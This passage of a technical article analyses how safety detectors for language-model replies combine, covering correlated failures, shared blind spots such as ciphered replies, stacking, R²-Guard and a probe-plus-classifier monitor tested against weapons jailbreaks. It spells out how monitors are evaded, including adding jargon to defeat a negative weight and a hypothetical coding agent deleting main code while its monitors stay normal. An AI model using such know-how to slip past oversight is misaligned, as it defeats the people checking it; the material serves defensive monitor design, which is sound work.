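compared with 4% under independence, so φ is 0.56. The detectors share no training data and no code, and their errors on any particular kind of reply are independent.

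Adding detectors to a majority vote can increase the miss rate. In this example, a vote among three detectors misses 18.5% of unsafe replies and a vote among five misses 18.9%. As more detectors are added, the miss rate approaches 20%, the miss rate of a single detector. The extra detectors improve the vote on plain replies, where it was already good, but make it more likely to miss the coded ones, because most detectors miss those. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in their calculations, where adding versions beyond a certain number sometimes made the result worse.

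They also estimated how many more programs a majority vote needs when failures are not independent. They assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a spread of difficulty in which at most 10% of programs failed on any one input. Under these assumptions, it took 17 programs to get the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independence gives only five. Nobody had measured a real spread, so they chose one that seemed reasonable.

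### The Knight and Leveson experiment

A year later, Knight and Leveson (1986) published a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

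Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They actually did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

φ can understate the dependence between two programs' failures. In one pair, a Virginia program failed 323 times and an Irvine program failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures. Yet φ for this pair is only 0.59, the highest value their unequal failure rates allow.

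About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs, and these shared faults were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after another group's experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

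The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by students with less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson said it showed that calculations based on independence overstate the reliability of multi-version programming, not that the method is useless. The question is relevant again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. Ghanem reports that two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and again found substantial common failure.

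### How deliberate diversity can offset shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, so an item that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own difficulties. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the error probabilities under two methods, the joint error rate becomes

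average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so detectors built by different methods can do better together than independent ones if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other.

Take the detector that misses 5% of plain replies and 80% of coded ones. The table shows what happens when it is paired with three other detectors, each of which also misses 20% overall:

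| Second detector misses | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of plain replies, 80% of coded ones | 13% | 0.56 |
| 20% of each | 4% | 0 |
| 24% of plain replies, 4% of coded ones | 1.6% | −0.15 |

The second row shows that independence doesn't require both detectors to find every reply equally hard. It is enough that one of them does.

Detectors that use different methods can still make the same errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish diversity in how people build versions of a program, diversity in the versions themselves, and diversity in when they fail. The first two make the third more likely, but only the third improves reliability. A probe and a text classifier differ in design, but a team has to measure whether they miss different replies.

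Another option is to keep the same program and vary its input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight did this with the programs from the 1986 study. When an input made a program fail, Ammann and Knight ran the program again on a slightly altered input. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The equivalent for a monitor would be to score a paraphrase of the reply. This might help with a miss caused by odd wording, but not with one caused by a lack of knowledge about the chemistry.

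Littlewood and Miller also considered how best to distribute methods among the versions. They found an optimal way to do this for certain systems that work as long as one version does, which is how the either rule treats unsafe replies. They found no comparably simple result for a two-out-of-three vote without constraints that nobody can check in practice.

### Why pairwise correlations don't settle the all-miss rate

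The all-miss rate, β, is the share of items on which every detector is wrong, and it limits how well any vote can perform. The detectors' miss rates and pairwise φ determine β exactly when there are two detectors, but not when there are three.

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of unsafe replies and every pair misses 5% together, so φ is 0.06 for every pair. Both of these patterns fit:

| Share of unsafe replies missed by | First pattern | Second pattern |
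|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50% | 55% |
| Exactly one | 45% | 30% |
| Exactly two | 0% | 15% |
| All three | 5% | 0% |

In the first pattern, each detector is the only one to miss 15% of unsafe replies, and all three miss another 5%. In the second, each detector is the only one to miss 10%, and each pair misses another 5% that the third detector catches. In both patterns, each detector misses 20% in total and any two detectors have 5% in common. Flagging a reply when any detector fires would miss 5% of unsafe replies in the first pattern and none in the second.

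These are the two extremes. If all three detectors miss a share t of the replies, then each pair must miss a further 5% − t that the third catches, and each detector must miss 10% + t alone. None of these shares can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 5%. The Q-statistic, the double-fault rate and the tetrachoric correlation don't narrow this range, because they are all calculated from the same two-by-two tables.

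Even zero correlation between each pair of models' errors doesn't determine β. In Chen's example proving the general result, three models are each wrong half the time, and every two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none.

### Measurements on 67 language models

Chen tested whether this matters in practice by giving mathematics questions to 67 language models from 21 providers. Because these models were answering questions rather than monitoring replies, the results show what can happen in a large group of systems but can't be applied directly to detectors of unsafe replies.

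Of the 330 questions that every model answered, all 67 models were wrong on 17 (5.2%). Chen also estimated this rate, β, from the tetrachoric correlations of every pair, assuming that the hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution, and got 2.3%. The observed rate was more than twice this estimate, but it rests on only 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The choice of correlation made a much larger difference. The average φ was 0.53 and the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. In a simplified model with one correlation for all pairs, the tetrachoric figure gives a β of 2.1%. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used φ instead and got 0.16%, which made the real rate look 32 times too high rather than 2.5 times.

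The remaining gap grew with the number of models. For random pairs, prediction and reality matched, as they must, but for all 67 models the ratio was 2.5. Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model. If a share π of questions does so, and the models err independently at a rate α on the rest, then for m models

β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose all models fail on 5% of questions (π), and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (α). The share of questions on which every model fails (β) is then 8.8% for two models and almost exactly 5% for ten, and adding more barely changes it. Under a joint normal distribution, questions can be very hard but never impossible, so the predicted β keeps falling towards zero as models are added. Data on pairs of models can't distinguish the two cases.

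Questions can also appear impossible because the answer key is wrong. In a smaller test, Chen guarded against this by keeping only programming problems whose reference solution passed the tests used on the models' programs. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems, 1.7 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. Labels for monitors need the same check. If 2% of the replies labelled "unsafe" are harmless, good detectors will pass nearly all of them, and β will appear to be about 2% even if the detectors never all miss the same harmful reply.

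The form of the answer also affected whether all the models failed on the same question. On a multiple-choice science test, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When 18 models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, all 18 were wrong on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. A monitor also chooses between fixed options, but one that flags only 1% of safe replies will rarely catch an unsafe one by chance.

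The direct way to estimate β is to count the unsafe replies that every detector misses, but a reliable estimate requires many unsafe replies. If three detectors never all miss the same reply in a set of 60 unsafe replies, the true rate at which all three miss could still be as high as 6%.

### Diversity measures and accuracy

Choosing the detectors with the lowest correlations may not improve the combined result much. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles and Their Relationship with the Ensemble Accuracy*, compared ten measures of diversity, including φ, the Q-statistic and the double-fault rate. They found only a loose relationship between these measures and the improvement from combining classifiers, and doubted that the measures were much use for building ensembles on real problems.

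Low correlation can come from a useless detector. A detector that flags replies at random has a φ of zero with every other detector and adds no information.

Chen's results show a milder form of this. Across all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. This happened because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Lower correlation seemed to help, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. When Chen compared only models of similar accuracy, voting among three different models beat voting among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The average φ was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model.

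## What a second classifier can and cannot recover

Suppose three detectors give scores of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10 to both a soup recipe and a reply that explains, in a simple cipher, how to make a nerve agent. The second classifier receives the same three scores for each, so it must either block both or pass both.

### The argument step by step

1. The second classifier receives only the detectors' scores.
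2. It makes the same decision whenever it receives the same scores.
3. Replies with the same scores therefore get the same decision.
4. Training changes which scores the second classifier flags, but not which replies have those scores.
5. So no amount of training will separate the coded reply from the recipe.

Scores with several decimal places rarely match exactly, so the argument is more useful when applied to classes of replies than to individual ones. If coded and safe replies have the same distribution of scores, any rule based on those scores that flags 1% of safe replies also flags 1% of coded ones.

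Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Because the decision depends only on the scores, and the scores only on the reply,

I(truth; decision) ≤ I(truth; scores) ≤ I(truth; reply).

On a test set that is half unsafe, a reply's true label carries 1 bit of information. A detector whose verdicts are right 90% of the time on both classes supplies 0.53 bits of it, and no rule applied to those verdicts can recover the other 0.47.

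The same ordering holds for recall. At any given false positive rate, no rule that uses only the scores can have higher recall than a threshold on their joint likelihood ratio, and the best possible rule for the replies themselves has recall at least as high. Better training closes the gap between the fitted rule and the likelihood ratio. Closing the remaining gap requires better detectors, or detectors that pass on more information, such as a separate score for each type of harm.

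Random decisions are an exception to step 2, but they don't help. A coin toss that is independent of whether a reply is coded flags safe and coded replies at the same rate.

A second classifier can detect more if it also uses past scores, because a series of scores contains more information than one set. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models monitors that watch AI agents over time. Some violations don't affect the monitors' readings at first but gradually change something that a monitor measures. The difference from normal readings then grows in proportion to time, or to the square of time if the effect is less direct. Other violations never affect anything the monitors measure, so waiting doesn't help detect them. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but this result follows from the model's equations and doesn't depend on those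 numbers.

The argument also requires the detectors' scores to have the same joint distribution on unsafe replies as on safe ones, not just the same distribution for each detector. Suppose two detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on safe replies. On one class of unsafe replies, each detector's scores are distributed as they are on safe replies, but the correlation is zero. Neither detector alone can separate this class from safe replies, but the two detectors disagree strongly much more often on it. A rule that flags the 1% of safe replies with the largest disagreements would catch about 25% of the class. A logistic regression on the two scores can't learn this rule unless it also gets the size of the disagreement as an input.

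### When the second classifier also reads the item

A second classifier that reads the reply as well as the scores is not limited to the information in the scores. It might detect that a reply is in cipher and decode it. But it is then another detector and can make its own mistakes. If it is a language model trained on much the same data as the other detectors, it may fail on the same replies.

Access to the item doesn't guarantee a gain either. Chen trained routers to read a question and choose which of 15 language models should answer it. A logistic regression on the question's words raised accuracy from 90.1%, for the best single model, to 90.6%. That was about 9% of the gain from a perfect choice, and the confidence interval included zero. Two routers that were more flexible did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, picked the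 same model every time. Chen argues that a question's wording reveals little about which model will be right when the best ones disagree. A monitor's second classifier has more information, because it can read the reply and compare it with the scores.

### The limit for equally correlated detectors

Even when the detectors react to unsafe replies, correlation between their scores limits what combining them can achieve. Suppose K detectors each have separation d, and every pair of scores has correlation ρ among safe replies and the same correlation among unsafe ones. Here ρ applies to graded scores, unlike φ, which describes errors in verdicts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best rule is to add them, because the detectors are interchangeable.

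The mean of the sum is Kd higher on unsafe replies than on safe ones. Its variance is K, one unit for each score, plus ρ for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs. The squared separation is therefore

d′² = (Kd)² / (K + K(K − 1)ρ) = Kd² / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

As K grows, this approaches d²/ρ. Each score contains noise that all the detectors share, with variance ρ, and noise of its own, with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging removes the detectors' own noise but not the shared noise.

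With d = 1.5 and a 1% false positive rate, recall is:

| Detectors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 42% | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 85% | 57% | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 69% | 38% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | at most 85% | at most 42% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand detectors do no better than two independent ones. In general, K equally correlated detectors are worth

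K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. This way of counting comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who studied how to combine estimates from sources with correlated errors. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated the error that remains after consulting several correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts that would leave the same error. They called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low".

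Most of the benefit comes from the first few detectors. Chen gives the reduction in the variance of the average when one more detector joins k others, which for scores with variance 1 is

(1 − ρ) / (k(k + 1)).

At ρ = 0.5, adding a second detector reduces the variance by 0.25, but adding a tenth reduces it by less than 0.006. If each detector costs the same to run, the tenth gives very little benefit for its cost.

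The same theory has been used to study groups of people. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, calculated how well an ideal group would detect a signal, given the group's size, each member's sensitivity and the correlation between members' observations. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, compared real groups with this ideal. His eight subjects looked at screens of nine gauges and decided, alone or in groups of up to seven, which of two distributions the readings came from. In some trials, he correlated the readings that different members saw. As predicted, groups did better with more members and worse with correlated readings. Larger groups also fell further short of the ideal, perhaps partly because some members made less effort.

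The limit applies only if every new detector shares the same noise with the others. Suppose a team has five detectors with d = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, which together catch 35% of unsafe replies. A sixth detector of the same kind raises recall to 36%. A sixth that is equally good but independent of the other five raises it to 55%, if the second classifier gives it enough weight.

### When correlation helps

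Correlation can also improve detection. Suppose a text classifier has d′ = 1.5, but technical language raises its score whether or not the reply is unsafe. A second detector measures only how technical the language is. Its scores have the same distribution on safe and unsafe replies, so its d′ is zero. The correlation between the two detectors' scores is 0.8.

The best rule subtracts 0.8 times the jargon score from the text classifier's score. This leaves the distance between the means at 1.5 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. The separation rises to 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, and recall at a 1% false positive rate rises from 20% to 57%.

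The threshold is 2.33 for the text classifier alone and 1.40 for the corrected score. The text classifier alone would flag a chemistry lecture with a text score of 2.5 and a jargon score of 2.2, but the lecture's corrected score is only 0.74, so it passes. A plainly worded reply with a text score of 2.0 and a jargon score of −0.5 has a corrected score of 2.4, so the rule flags it.

For any two detectors with bell-curve scores and the same correlation on safe and unsafe replies, the best possible separation is

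d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

Rearranging shows how much the second detector contributes:

d′² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²).

The contribution is zero only when d₂ = ρd₁, because the second score then differs between safe and unsafe replies by exactly as much as the first score would lead us to expect. The table keeps the text classifier's d′ at 1.5 and the correlation at 0.8:

| d′ of the second detector | Its weight, if the text classifier's is 1 | Combined d′ | Recall |
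|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 2.5 | 57% |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 23% |

So a detector that is useless on its own can help far more than one as good as the text classifier. At a correlation of 0.8, noise usually moves both scores in the same direction, so it is a plausible explanation when both scores are high and much less plausible when only one is.

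The combined d′ in these examples is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between two groups relative to how far noise usually moves the scores in that direction. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses the same distance to explain Clemen and Winkler's result. When all the detectors react equally to unsafe replies, the gap between the groups lies in the direction of the shared noise, which is why correlation lowers the combined d′ so much in that case.

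Similar effects occur in other detection problems. *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* considers an observer whose responses to several locations contain common noise. This noise makes it harder to tell whether a target is present. But if the task is to say which location contains the target, the common noise cancels out because it raises or lowers every response equally. For a given total amount of noise, a noise correlation of r then multiplies the effective d′ by 1/√(1 − r), which is about 1.4 when r is 0.5. In simulations, *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) found that as the correlation grew stronger, a few weak signals among many measurements became easier to detect, and the advantage of methods that used the correlation also grew.

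Most of the simpler combination rules can't exploit this effect because they never lower the combined score when one detector's score rises. The Choquet integral has the same restriction. With the text classifier and the jargon detector, a plain average catches 6% of unsafe replies, and an either rule with equal thresholds catches about 16%. A weighted sum with non-negative weights catches at most 20%, which it reaches by ignoring the jargon detector.

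This is a drawback of Breiman's restriction to non-negative weights, but relying on a negative weight is risky. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that the combined result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. If an update to one detector cuts the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4, and nobody changes the weights or the cut-off, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 8%. An attacker can also exploit the negative weight by adding harmless jargon. If this raises the jargon score by one standard deviation without changing the text classifier's score, recall falls from 57% to 12%.

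A team can at least measure the correlation on safe replies, which are plentiful. A negative weight is easier to defend if the correlation is stable there and someone can explain where the noise comes from. It is also worth checking that attackers can't easily raise the subtracted score.

### Shared noise and shared blind spots

Detectors can miss the same unsafe replies because of shared noise or a shared blind spot. Shared noise, such as the effect of technical language, shifts several detectors' scores together on both safe and unsafe replies. A shared blind spot is a class of unsafe replies, such as the coded replies, that every detector scores the same way it scores safe ones. A second classifier can help correct only the misses caused by shared noise.

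Suppose 30% of unsafe replies fall into a shared blind spot. Even if a rule catches every other unsafe reply, its recall at a 1% false positive rate is at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 70.3%.

This holds for any number of detectors and any way of combining their scores. If the detectors have d′ = 1.5 on the other 70% and their noise is independent, recall is 15% for one detector, 30% for two, 60% for five and 70% for ten, and adding more detectors doesn't raise it further.

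Relaxing the threshold helps much more with shared noise than with a blind spot. With unlimited detectors and shared noise of ρ = 0.5, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% increases recall from 42% to 80%. With the 30% blind spot, the same change increases recall only from 70% to 73%, because the rule flags replies in the blind spot no more often than it flags negatives.

Nagaraj and Lee make the same distinction for their monitors. Shared noise limits how much averaging the monitors can reduce variance, so detection is slower but still possible. Their example of a complete blind spot is a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but don't check what those operations affect. If the agent stops deleting files from a scratch copy and deletes the same number from the main version of the code, every reading stays normal. More counters would have the same blind spot,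 so the monitor to add is one that checks the targets.

Comparing correlations on safe and unsafe replies helps distinguish shared noise from a shared blind spot. Shared noise correlates the scores on both kinds of reply. In the example with a 30% blind spot, the scores are uncorrelated on safe replies but have a correlation of 0.32 on unsafe ones, because all the detectors tend to score replies in the blind spot low and the other unsafe replies higher. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some unsafe replies may be harder to detect than others without being in a blind spot. The team still needs to read the replies with low scores and look for something they have in common.

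### The 1 − β ceiling and how scores can pass it

Another limit applies to rules that choose one detector's verdict. If every detector is wrong about an item, any verdict the rule chooses is wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the all-miss rate. Chen proves this for routers, votes and cascades, and traces the limit to Kuncheva's "Oracle", an imaginary combiner that is right whenever at least one of its members is.

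The most that such a rule can gain over the best single detector is

share of items the best detector gets wrong − β.

On Chen's 330 mathematics questions, the best of the 67 models was right 83.6% of the time, and perfect selection would have added 11.2 points to reach the ceiling of 94.8%. On the multiple-choice science test, the best model was right 84.6% of the time, and the ceiling was 100% because every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Chen recommends measuring β before building a router, because if the ceiling is barely above the best model's accuracy, the router can't improve accuracy enough to justify building it. The disappointing routers show that even a high ceiling is little assurance of a large improvement.

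For a monitor, the equivalent ceiling on recall is 1 minus the share of unsafe replies that every detector misses. The argument is the same as for the limit on scores, but with verdicts as the inputs. The second classifier gets the same input for every reply that no detector flags, so it can catch the unsafe ones only by flagging them all, including nearly all safe traffic.

Graded scores can exceed this ceiling. Suppose two independent detectors each have a threshold of 2.33 and both give a reply a score of 2.0. Neither raises an alarm, so any voting rule lets the reply through. The scores add up to 4.0, and dividing by √2 to restore a standard deviation of 1 gives 2.83. This is above 2.33, so a rule that adds the scores flags the reply at the same 1% false positive rate. If the reply is unsafe, both detectors missed it, but their scores together contained enough evidence to catch it.

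Two detectors with d′ = 1.5 each miss 79.6% of unsafe replies at a threshold of 2.33. Both miss 63.3%, so choosing between their verdicts can catch at most 36.7%. Adding their scores catches 41.9%. The sum catches some replies that neither detector flags (11.7% of all unsafe replies) and misses some that at least one detector flags (6.5%). Reaching 36.7% with verdicts would require flagging every reply that either detector flags, which doubles the false positive rate to about 2%.

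A team therefore can't tell from a high all-miss rate alone how much a second classifier could recover, because some of the missed replies may have scores just below the thresholds and others may belong to a shared blind spot. To find out, the team can compare the combined scores of unsafe replies that every detector missed with those of safe replies that no detector flagged. If the AUROC for this comparison is well above 0.5, the thresholds discarded useful evidence, and combining the scores may recover some of it. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 and the scores show no unusual pattern of disagreement, the team needs a detector that uses different information.

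## Trained combinations in language-model monitors

Detecting false statements is a good test of stacking because a language model can show uncertainty about an answer in several ways. It may assign low probabilities to the words in its answer, give different answers when asked again, or call the answer false when asked to check it. A detector can use any of these signs without looking up the answer.

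*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* turned each sign into a confidence score from 0 to 1 and combined the scores in a weighted average. Users tune the weights on answers they have graded. The tuned average usually outperformed the individual scores, but the tests covered only short answers and data from the same source as the tuning data. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, later tested longer answers, other second classifiers and transfer to new data.

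### Stacking scores for false statements

They used five kinds of score. In each case, a high score means the answer is probably right.

| Kind of score | What it measures | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model found the words it wrote | None |
| Consistency | How well ten more answers to the same question agree with the first | Ten more answers, plus comparisons |
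| Hybrid | Consistency and token probabilities together | The same |
| Self-assessment | Whether the model judges its own answer to be true | One more answer |
| Claim graph (long answers only) | How well ten more answers support each claim | Ten more answers, all split into claims |

They compared four second classifiers: a penalised logistic regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a weighted average with non-negative weights that added up to 1.

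The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of the nine datasets, two contained maths problems, two contained factual questions, two contained programming problems, and one tested reading comprehension. The other two asked for a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom, and the second classifier judged each claim in these paragraphs separately. Chauhan and colleagues pooled the two programming sets for the main test, which left eight test sets for each of the four models, or 32 settings. In each setting, they split the data at random 25 times, trained on up to 70% and tested on the other 30%.

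Test cases showed whether each program worked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the other answers against a reference. Two people checked 400 grades for short answers. One agreed with Flash on 98.8% of them and the other on 96.2%, and the two agreed with each other on 97.5%.

The best of the four second classifiers had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. In the other two, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.850 against 0.857 and 0.782 against 0.784. Over the 20 short-answer settings, the average gain was about 0.03. The largest gain was on a set of maths problems answered by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.898. Gains on programs were 0.01 to 0.02.

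The best single score and the best of the four second classifiers were both picked by their results on the test data, which gives each side an advantage. Using logistic regression in every setting removes the advantage for stacking, and it still beats the best single score in 25 settings, ties in five and loses in two, to two decimal places. That is a strong result for stacking, but the study didn't include a plain average of all the scores, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required training.

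The combining methods needed few labelled answers. The weighted average stopped improving after 100 to 200, and logistic regression after 200 to 300 in most short-answer settings. The tree-based methods needed 300 to 500. But wrong answers were common in these datasets, making up between 6% and 92% of answers, whereas a random sample of 200 replies may include no unsafe ones when harm is rare.

Training also improved calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 31% of the time, yet most of its confidence scores were much higher. The weighted average and the logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83, but the average gap between the score and the frequency of right answers was 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for the logistic regression. A weighted average can't go below its lowest input, whereas logistic regression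 has a constant term that can shift every score down.

Chauhan and colleagues also trained the combination on one dataset and tested it on a related one, for example training on one set of maths problems and testing on the other. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the same dataset it was tested on.

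### Why token probabilities alone add little

The 20 short-answer settings show how much the gain depends on which scores are available:

| Scores available | Settings where the combination beat the best single score | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities only | 11 of 20 | 0.007 |
| Scores that need only the text of the answers | 19 of 20 | 0.028 |
| All | 18 of 20 | 0.031 |

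The six token-probability scores all summarise the same list of numbers. One is the lowest probability in the answer, and another is the average gap between the two most probable words at each step. On one set of maths problems, each score had an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Combining all six gave 0.737, slightly less than the best one alone, because each score added almost no information to the others, too little to make up for the error in estimating the weights.

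The scores can also share a weakness, because a model may assign the words of a false answer as high a probability as those of a true one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, all six scores had an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing, and so did their combination. Comparing repeated answers gave 0.845. The model assigned its words a high probability each time, but the words often differed from one answer to the next.

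### What the false-statement tests leave open

Chauhan and colleagues didn't test transfer between subjects, such as from maths to factual questions, or between models. Transfer between models looks risky. On SimpleQA, the best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o but was nearly useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second classifier trained on GPT-4o's answers could reasonably give that score a large weight and then do badly on Gemini's answers.

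They also did not measure recall at a low false positive rate. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, an increase in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 would raise recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 16% to 21%. The actual gain may be larger or smaller, because AUROC counts improvements at every threshold, including thresholds no monitor would use.

Finally, the detectors were tested on accidental errors, with nobody trying to fool them. Monitors for harmful content face people who reword an attack until it gets through, so the good results may not carry over.

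### R²-Guard and logical rules

Some monitors for harmful content give a separate score for each kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. A simple way to reach a verdict is to use the highest score. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses logical rules instead. Some rules link a kind of harm to the verdict, such as "if a text promotes self-harm, it is unsafe." Others link two kinds of harm, such as "if a text gives instructions for self-harm, it promotes self-harm." Each rule has a weight, and a conclusion that breaks a rule with a high weight becomes less likely but is still possible.

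Suppose the detectors give a text a probability of 0.8 for self-harm and 0.4 for being unsafe overall. The only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 2. The second stage considers every combination of yes and no, and multiplies the detectors' probabilities for it. If the combination obeys the rule, it multiplies the result by e², or about 7.4:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Detectors' probabilities | Obeys the rule | Result |
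|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two combinations in which the text is unsafe make up 68% of the total, so the probability that it is unsafe rises from 40% to 68%.

If every rule links one kind of harm directly to the verdict, the calculation simplifies to

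odds of unsafe = overall odds × the product, over all kinds of harm, of 1 / (1 − sᵢ(1 − e^(−wᵢ))),

where sᵢ is the score for one kind of harm and wᵢ is the weight of its rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this version is close to a logistic regression on transformed scores. It also counts near-identical categories twice unless training reduces their weights.

Rules that link one kind of harm to another add interactions between the detectors' scores. Suppose the self-harm score is only 0.2 and the overall probability is again 0.4. The direct rule alone raises the overall probability to 0.45. If another detector gives 0.9 for self-harm instructions, and a second rule with weight 2 links instructions to self-harm by implication, the overall probability rises to 0.55.

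The number of combinations doubles with each added kind of harm. With 20 kinds and a verdict, there are about two million. Kang and Li reduce this by grouping related kinds and applying the rules to one group at a time. Four groups of five would need 256 combinations. In their tests, grouping cut the reasoning step to 6% of its original time and was just as accurate on average.

The weights can come from labelled texts or from simulated scores. Kang and Li simulate data by drawing random scores, discarding sets that contradict the rules, and labelling a set unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. On the two datasets where they compared the methods, simulated data worked about as well as real data. This is surprising because the simulated labels are just the verdicts of an either rule. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the form of the calculation, which adds up moderate evidence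 from several scores.

The main test isolates the effect of the combining rule better than most, because R²-Guard and the maximum rule use the same three detectors: OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5. Performance is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Across six datasets, this averaged 0.776 for the best single detector, 0.816 for the maximum and 0.869 for R²-Guard. On TwinSafety, a set Kang and Li built to be difficult, the maximum scored 0.653, below the 0.737 of LlamaGuard alone. R²-Guard scored 0.758 there and also beat the best of its three detectors on every other set.

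Combining the scores helped here, but the test doesn't show that logical rules are needed, because Kang and Li didn't compare them with a logistic regression on the same scores. The precision figures also come from test sets, not live traffic.

The results against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, are weaker evidence. In one set of tests, R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of the attacks and the maximum rule flagged 74.7%, both at a threshold of 0.5. All the test prompts were unsafe. When their weights are positive, R²-Guard's rules can only raise the overall probability, so it would flag more prompts at a fixed threshold even if it ranked them no better.

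### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison for a system intended for live use. They tested detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get Claude to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each system's threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of ordinary public chats.

One pair of detectors combined a probe on Claude's activations with a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Another pair combined the same text classifier with one about a third of its size. Each pair's score was a weighted average of its two detectors' logits. The pair with the probe let through far fewer successful attacks than either detector alone, while the pair of text classifiers improved only modestly on the better of the two.

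The gain comes from combining the detectors, because the detectors themselves and the refusal rate stayed the same. Choosing the weights on the test data can explain only a little of the gain, since equal weights did nearly as well for the pair with the probe. The second pair shows that adding any detector at random isn't enough. The 0.1% refusal rate applies only to ordinary chats. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so scientists may see a higher rate.

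The evidence for the complete system is less clear, because several things changed at once. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
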